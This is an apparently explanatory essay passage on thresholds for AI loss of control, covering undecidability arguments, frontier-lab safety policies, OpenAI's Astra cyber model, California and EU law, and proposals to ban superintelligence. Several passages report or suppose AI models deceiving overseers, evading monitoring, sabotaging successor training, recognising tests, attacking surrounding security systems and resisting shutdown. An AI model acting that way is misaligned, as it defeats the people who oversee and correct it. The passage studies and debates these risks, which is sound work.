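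Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that considering only finite systems does not remove the difficulty. Checking one finite system is possible in principle but may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about $10^{44}$ positions, too many for any computer to go through. A guarantee that covers every possible finite system is again undecidable, and Gumbau Mezquita thinks AI needs such a guarantee because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them.

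Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no program can always tell whether a system will still be safe after its next change. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. This doesn't follow because, as CSER pointed out, a result about arbitrary systems doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. A system with a fixed gatekeeper that admits only changes with a safety proof can keep changing for years and remain provably safe.

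### A threshold that home computers cross

The proof requires a machine to be universal, meaning able to run any program. This threshold is sharp, because a machine is either universal or not, but very low. Apart from its limited memory, a home computer from the 1980s is universal. So is a person with paper, pencil and rubber, as Alfonseca and colleagues note, quoting Turing. Making the machine more intelligent adds nothing to the proof. Undecidability alone is not enough to cause loss of control, because it also applies to ordinary computers, which people have controlled for decades.

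Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and can be confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, partly because programs that learn are harder to predict. The doubt is reasonable, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the question. The answer depends on what the machine can do and how well people understand it, so the proof does not remove the need for a capability threshold.

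Parts that are not universal can become universal together. A Turing machine's control unit can hold only a fixed amount of information, and its tape only stores symbols, so neither could run every program alone, but together they can. The combination does cross a threshold, but a harmless one, since any cheap computer is already above it.

### Yampolskiy's argument that AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a much broader conclusion from impossibility results. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence and can hope at best for "safer AI". He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He also says, without proof, that several AIs are harder to make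 safe than one. A later theorem on combined systems gives this claim some support.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger may need a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

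He argues that explicit control fails because a machine ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or not. He also argues that delegated control fails because the machine is in charge, and that the two kinds in between trade control against safety without guaranteeing either.

The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every conceivable order. But passengers have not lost control of a car that responds to "Disobey!" with an error message, because its brakes still work. The argument rules out perfect control combined with perfect safety. Yampolskiy considers this enough, because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. Yet a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is better than a one-in-two chance, and much AI safety work aims at that kind of improvement.

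Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. One is a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model it. But people can switch off a computer without a model of what it is computing. A superintelligence might be capable enough to prevent that, but the theorem does not show that it would be.

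Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy agrees that the problem deserves detailed study before anyone declares it unsolvable. In a later book, according to SciTechDaily, he argues that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. This position applies the gatekeeper's rule to the whole technology. It doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem, and people can debate its advantages and disadvantages.

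Stuart Russell, whom Fox quotes, answers such arguments by pointing out that people design AI systems. If we had to control a highly intelligent machine that had arrived from outer space, he writes, "we would be toast". Fox worries that the difference between AI systems and such a machine is shrinking, because developers understand so little of how their most advanced systems work. Developers write the training procedure, but training produces a program that nobody wrote and nobody can fully read. No theorem rules out a safety proof for that program, but its developers have much less to base one on than if they had designed it part by part.

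## The danger levels AI companies have written into their own rules

Companies that build modern AI models rely on safety tests, since nobody has produced a safety proof for such a model. Many of these companies have published rules that set safeguards according to the test results. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such rules.

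### From a threat to a threshold

A company first describes how a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group break into the control systems of a power grid. From this description, known as a threat model, the company works out which ability the model would need and makes that the threshold. It then tests its models to estimate how close they are to the threshold. If one reaches it, the company has to take a step it has announced in advance, such as tightening security or delaying the release.

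The company also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's first rules, from 2023, required the tests to raise the alarm while a model still had only a sixth of the "effective compute" needed to reach the threshold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the margin should be.

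Companies now rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has acted as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model had reached one. Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution is sensible, but the people who judge how uncertain they are work for the company that wants to release the model.

### The levels closest to loss of control

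The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two danger levels, High and the more dangerous Critical. Self-improvement is the area closest to loss of control. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can carry out "fully automated AI R&D". Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

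OpenAI has to protect a model against theft at the High level and halt development at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. The Critical level roughly corresponds to Bostrom's crossover, where a machine contributes more to its own improvement than people do. OpenAI has no threshold for a model that can copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running, and lists this ability only as a research topic. Yet such a model could make an off switch useless without doing any AI research.

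Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In February 2025 it added levels for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out intermediate steps towards a goal, which might include deceiving the people in charge. A model reaches the lower level if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without extra safeguards the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company planned to have software monitor the model's written reasoning. It had not settled on a response for a model that could reason in ways the monitoring would miss.

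Of the three companies' levels, this one comes closest to describing loss of control. It also takes defences into account, since the danger depends on whether overseers can follow what the model is thinking. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version merges the misalignment levels with those for AI research and adds "tracked" levels alongside the critical ones. The commentary calls this version an improvement but objects that it still leaves most decisions to the company's judgement.

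Anthropic has two relevant thresholds. One concerns AI systems with "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. For example, an AI that helps train its successor could tamper with the training. Because Anthropic counts access as well as ability, a model can cross this threshold without changing if the company gives it more to do.

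Anthropic's other threshold, for automated research, resembles OpenAI's Critical level in self-improvement. Anthropic's definition is more elaborate, and the company has revised it twice since February 2026.

### What a company must do when a model crosses the line

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

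Anthropic promises to report on the abilities and tendencies of any system that could commit catastrophic sabotage, on how it monitors the system, and on the overall risk. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts such an argument. It claims, for instance, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, which would weaken much of the evidence.

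Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the company that paused will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore promises to delay only in certain cases, mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its serious competitors have strong safeguards. It says it would consider pausing in other cases too.

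The argument has some force, but it makes the threshold much weaker. If rivals are close behind and have poor safeguards, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop when a model crosses the threshold. Bostrom and Russell expect people to lose control in this same situation, because everyone is racing.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

In 2026, OpenAI put a model at its Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal.

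On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level, and by 1 September it was sure that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

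*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical levels. The company therefore had to work out its responses while developing Astra. It moved the model into more isolated test environments and paused any work on it that did not meet the new security standard. OpenAI had already begun tightening security after the July incident at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

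OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, in which automated detectors pass signs of trouble to more powerful systems and then to people. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

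Outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised what was being tested would also have avoided attacking those systems.

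A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity without escaping human control, but the level is relevant to loss of control because hacking is one of Bostrom's six abilities. OpenAI now separates the danger that criminals might use Astra for an attack from the danger that Astra might take harmful action nobody authorised. The second danger exists during development, before any customer has access, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late for it.

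In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Axios also reported that most of the document dated back to 2023.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The two accounts differ mainly over whether this still counts as a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture, which would matter most for dangers that arise when abilities from different areas combine.

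### Measuring how fast AI improves AI

The number of research tasks that AI agents can complete doesn't measure how fast AI is improving AI. If every research project includes some tasks that agents usually fail, the speed of research still depends on how fast people do those tasks, even when agents do half of the work.

Anthropic tries to measure the pace itself. Its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. "Twice as fast" means as much progress in one year as one would otherwise see in two. If effective compute normally grows by a factor $g$ in a year, an acceleration by a factor $a$ gives

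$$\text{growth in one year} = g^{a}$$

In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so $g = 9$. The threshold is at $a = 2$, or 81-fold growth. Reaching this threshold is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

The definition also requires that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that it wants the threshold to capture the beginning of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", a process that feeds on itself, but admitted that this has proven difficult to define in practice. If AI tools make research far faster than it would be without them, but progress from other sources slows just as much, the overall pace stays the same and the threshold is not met.

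A company would passively lose control if it handed nearly all of its research to AI and its staff stopped understanding the work. If progress continued at its usual speed, a threshold based on speed would miss this. The other test, whether AI could replace the whole research staff, might catch it.

In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR had access to an unredacted version of the report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. With the policy's example baseline, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed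 the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to settle this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central estimate in METR's broader study is a doubling, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. On the example baseline, the ends of that range correspond to growth of 17-fold and 729-fold a year. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance has not yet risen enough to stop the process. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep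 confidential information from speeding up other developers.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for investors that the threshold had been met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on how fast its work was advancing as a whole, not on the observed behaviour of its existing models. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

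Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time. But Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

The threshold of 2 is a convention, since nothing special happens between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic chose 2 as a point on a smooth curve in the hope of giving warning before a sharp jump. A self-reinforcing process could start below 2, or might not start until well above it.

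Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several projects. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' tendencies systematically, including by studying their internal workings. These measures are meant to ensure that people can still notice and correct problems while AI does more of the research, but the policy does not require Anthropic to slow that research down.

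### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down, saying that developers must "pace the frontier", or keep the most capable models from advancing faster than safeguards can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on choices and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

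If Amodei is right, time is valuable because developers can use it to improve all of these things. In Russell's terms, pacing would widen the margin between the date when AI becomes uncontrollable and the date when people know how to control it. Pacing would help most if the danger rises smoothly. If there is a sharp threshold, going slower would still end in the same step across it, but people would have better tools when they took it.

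The difficulty is getting everyone to slow down together. Anthropic's policy rests on the claim that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, so slowing down requires rules that also bind its competitors. Amodei therefore proposes principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. The argument could be right even if Anthropic, as a leading company, also wants rules that hold back its rivals.

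OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text, but it has not proposed where to set the first threshold. Some campaigners want governments to ban AI above a certain level.

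### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly let companies choose the levels. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, they define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code does not set the level at which loss of control becomes unacceptable.

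California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats a model evading its developer's or user's control as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their thresholds, and how they handle the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also notify the state, normally within 15 days, if a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They don't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

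SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own published rules, but it doesn't prohibit a model at any level of capability. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the laws resemble them. The laws have also influenced company policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an additional document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new requirements. It has risk levels for loss of control, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not list among its three tracked areas.

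### One model, a model with tools, or many models

All these rules depend on what the company is testing. OpenAI recognises that what a model can do depends on its tools, since it describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". But its threshold concerns what "the model" can do, so it may miss specialised systems that could cross the threshold only by working together.

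Suppose a company has one system that is excellent at finding unknown flaws in software but cannot turn them into attacks, and a second that can write an attack for any flaw it is given but cannot find new ones. Neither is Critical under the first part of OpenAI's definition, because a Critical model has to do both. If an orchestrator passes the first system's discoveries to the second, the pair can do what the definition describes. Testers could discover this by giving one system the other as a tool, but the definition does not require them to test the combination.

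Anthropic's rules on when to publish a new risk analysis have a similar gap. Between its regular reports, Anthropic has to publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Both conditions concern a single model. If Anthropic used a new orchestrator to connect three models it had already assessed, neither condition would apply, whatever the three could do together, because none of the models would be new.

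Anthropic might still identify the combination in its regular reports, since they appear every three to six months and cover its "models and actions". But the policy calls for assessments "with respect to each in-scope model". Although it lets Anthropic analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, the danger here comes from combining models with different, complementary abilities.

These rules cover copies of one model better. No single copy could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, so that part of the threshold only makes sense for many copies working at once, and the limit on cost determines roughly how many. The measure of overall progress covers more, because it reflects everything that contributes to the company's research, including copies, specialised models, tools and orchestrators. A powerful combination would show up in this measure even if nobody had thought to test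 it. But the measure covers only AI research, so it would not detect a collective that was good at hacking or persuasion but no help in building better models.

The same measure makes another rule hard to apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. But the company declared the threshold met based on its overall progress and future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as having crossed it.

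Companies can assess an arrangement of agents separately. The GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) describes the model's tests and safeguards, and at the end of September OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. This is a sensible precedent, but it covers one company's product running on its own model, and testing larger numbers of cooperating agents is a separate problem.

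The laws also set their thresholds for individual models. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ poses a systemic risk. Twenty specialised systems that each took $8\times10^{24}$ operations to train would fall below both limits, although their total would exceed both. The EU Code does list a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk, so a company that signs it has a reason to consider how its model interacts with others. But the company's assessment still centres on its own model, and a customer can connect that model to a competitor's in an afternoon. None of the three companies' rules requires anyone to test the combined system.

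## Proposals to forbid AI systems above a legal limit

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want a law that forbids anyone to build AI above a fixed level of ability. Neither the companies' rules nor the laws in force in California and the European Union do this. Supporters of such a law have to choose something an inspector can check and attach a number or a definition to it. One of the most detailed attempts is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist with ties to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, though he wrote the essay in his own name.

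### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre thinks the most acute dangers come from the combination of strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has intelligence without generality, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, has generality without the other two.

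Aguirre argues that people can keep control of a carefully designed system if it lacks autonomy, generality or expert-level intelligence. Without autonomy, a system gives answers and people decide what to do with them. Without generality, it cannot anticipate what its operators might do outside its narrow field. Without expert-level intelligence, people can outthink it. He calls such systems "Tool AI" and does not claim they are harmless, but compares their danger to that of a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

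A system with all three could pursue a goal by itself, at expert level, across many fields. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably care about what people want, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. He also expects people to give control away. For example, a chief executive whose AI adviser is repeatedly right may end up just clicking "yes, go ahead". But an adviser that never acts by itself lacks autonomy, so people could passively lose control to a system below Aguirre's threshold.

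The properties are also hard to develop separately. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Often a programmer only has to run the model in a loop and give it tools.

Aguirre turns the three properties into five risk tiers:

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
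| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch nobody can remove |
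| RT-4 | Above either limit on computation | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The leading models of 2026 probably belong in RT-3 under these definitions. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is a general model that completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

Only RT-4 is an outright ban. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre relies on licensing and the threat of lawsuits. Their developers would be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable. Aguirre hopes companies will then choose not to build full AGI until they can make it safe.

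### Counting computation

The ban would set two limits on computation. The total used to produce any output of an AI system, counting both training and use, could not exceed $10^{27}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A running system could not exceed $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, a speed that takes about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the $10^{27}$ limit in about 116 days. When Aguirre wrote, no one had trained a system with $10^{27}$ FLOP.

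Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He accepts the error each proxy introduces because capability and risk are so hard to measure. Inspectors can count operations, but experts will never all agree on whether a system is an AGI. The only known way to build powerful general AI also takes enormous amounts of computation. Software crosses borders freely, but AI chips are as scarce and hard to make as enriched uranium, and nearly all of them depend on a few companies. Unlike uranium, a chip can also contain a lock that stops it from working without regular permission.

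These limits are high, and Aguirre intends them to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence. He doubts they would prevent the development of an AGI capable of serious harm unless they were much lower, so he adds the tiers and liability rules.

A draft treaty from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, sets its limit a thousand times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty would also ban further training of existing models with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

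Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore chose a limit below the level at which they expect danger. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit.

### Bans without a number

Other proposals set the limit at superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. The accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".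 It gives no way to test for this, or to decide how many scientists make a consensus.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that nobody would want to sign a workable version of the ban, because enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball was most worried by the condition about safety, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a law against child labour is far easier to carry out. Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of the statement as a demand, but a law against child labour still had to specify an age.

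In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Their announcement cited the July incident at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than outperforming everyone at nearly everything, and some existing models may already meet it.

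In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support it. A separate proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines superintelligence as AI systems that can escape human oversight, compromise national security and upend international stability, all without human direction. The definition makes no comparison with human abilities. An inspector applying it would have to establish, before anything went wrong, that a system could escape control.

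Governments have promised human control of AI without defining a level of capability that would threaten it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the United States, *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean any AI. The order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged, but the official term now covers even simple systems such as spam filters. An American ban on superintelligence would therefore need its own definition of the term, as the Sanders and Casar bill has.

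### Connecting systems that are each below the limit

Suppose a company owns three systems: one that is expert at finding flaws in software, one that can talk about anything but does nothing very well, and one that can operate a computer on its own, but only for routine jobs. Each is strong in one property, so under Aguirre's scheme each is in RT-1. Suppose also that an orchestrator connects them and the combined system is strong in all three properties.

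Aguirre's tiers appear to cover the combined system, because he counts several networks joined by ordinary software as one AI system. It would move up to RT-3. But the safeguards required before training would come too late, since the company trained the parts under RT-1, which requires nothing at that stage, and connecting them may take no further training. The authorities would first be able to object just before release.

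The liability rules have a smaller gap. A maker can claim that its system is passive only if the system would remain passive "even under modest modification". The exemption for narrow systems has no such condition, so the maker of the flaw-finder might keep the exemption even after a customer builds the flaw-finder into something dangerous.

The limit on total computation works better for combinations of systems. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed an output, including the training of every network involved. If twenty specialised systems each took $8\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train and all contribute to an answer, the total is $1.6\times10^{27}$ FLOP, over the limit. His summary of the tiers is less precise, because it applies the limit to "any model".

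The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed what passes from one system to the next. This rewards human involvement, but a company could exploit it by paying someone to rewrite the messages. The count is also hard to carry out because, taken literally, the rule means that when a model reads a web page written by another company's AI, all the computation behind that page is added to the model's count. Aguirre wants each output eventually to carry a certified record of its computation, which would help only if nearly every company kept one.

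Twenty copies of one model share a single training run, which counts only once, so the speed limit has to restrict them instead. How many copies it allows depends on the model. Aguirre's figures for the original GPT-4 imply that it needs about $4\times10^{15}$ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, so about 25,000 copies could legally work together. He estimates that o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length, needed about $10^{20}$ FLOP per second to solve certain puzzles as fast as a person, so a single copy working at that pace would use the whole allowance.

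MIRI's draft bans superintelligence "by any means". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they define AI as a computational system, so a collective with that ability would be illegal. However, the limits an inspector can measure apply to each training run. Twenty specialised systems trained with $8\times10^{23}$ FLOP each would all be legal, though together they used 16 times the limit for a single run.

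The company would need inspectors' approval for all twenty runs, and they could refuse. But the draft does not require them to add the runs together, and it encourages research on specialised systems that does not advance general abilities. If the company trained the twenty together as one system, the total would presumably count as one run. If it only wrote instructions for how they should cooperate, there would be no training run to count. It could also build the collective from models that were already over the limit when the treaty took effect, because the draft lets people keep using those.

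The rules on hardware cover collectives better. Chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster even in different buildings, so a collective that needs more than 16 H100s would have to run in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would mainly look for illegal training. One way to prevent such training is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Slow cables would hardly hinder agents that send each other text.

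Scher and colleagues put few restrictions on running models in their draft agreement because they did not think the systems of August 2025 could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that an agreement would also need to control how models are run once AI could substantially automate its own development. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in November 2026, so the draft may already need those controls.

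The Future of Life Institute's description of superintelligence could apply to a collective as easily as to a single machine, but the statement has no rule for the individual systems in a collective. The American bill is ambiguous because Sanders and Casar refer to "an artificial intelligence system" when they describe human-level ability, but to "AI systems" when they describe the ability to disempower humanity. If the drafters intended the plural to include systems acting together, it would cover a group whose members are harmless alone.

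### Objections to the limits

A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After $t$ years, a run of $C$ operations is therefore equivalent to a run of $3^t C$ operations today. At that rate, in just over four years a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce what a run at the $10^{24}$ limit produces now. Progress can also be sudden, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years of such progress at once.

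Aguirre replies that the authorities can lower the limit, and that even a temporary limit would provide more time. He accepts that computation might eventually become irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or ability. Scher and colleagues want to stop the improvement itself by restricting research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. They say they normally consider such restrictions a bad idea. But if the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, and a limit on computation alone would not prevent this.

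Developers could also break the limit in secret. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult to find those with fewer than 100. A cluster of 16 would take two years to reach the banned $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is too slow to be practical. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 100 could do it in about four months. Scher and colleagues would look for such clusters using sales records, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would also interview researchers, since they estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries could, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that were developing superintelligence.

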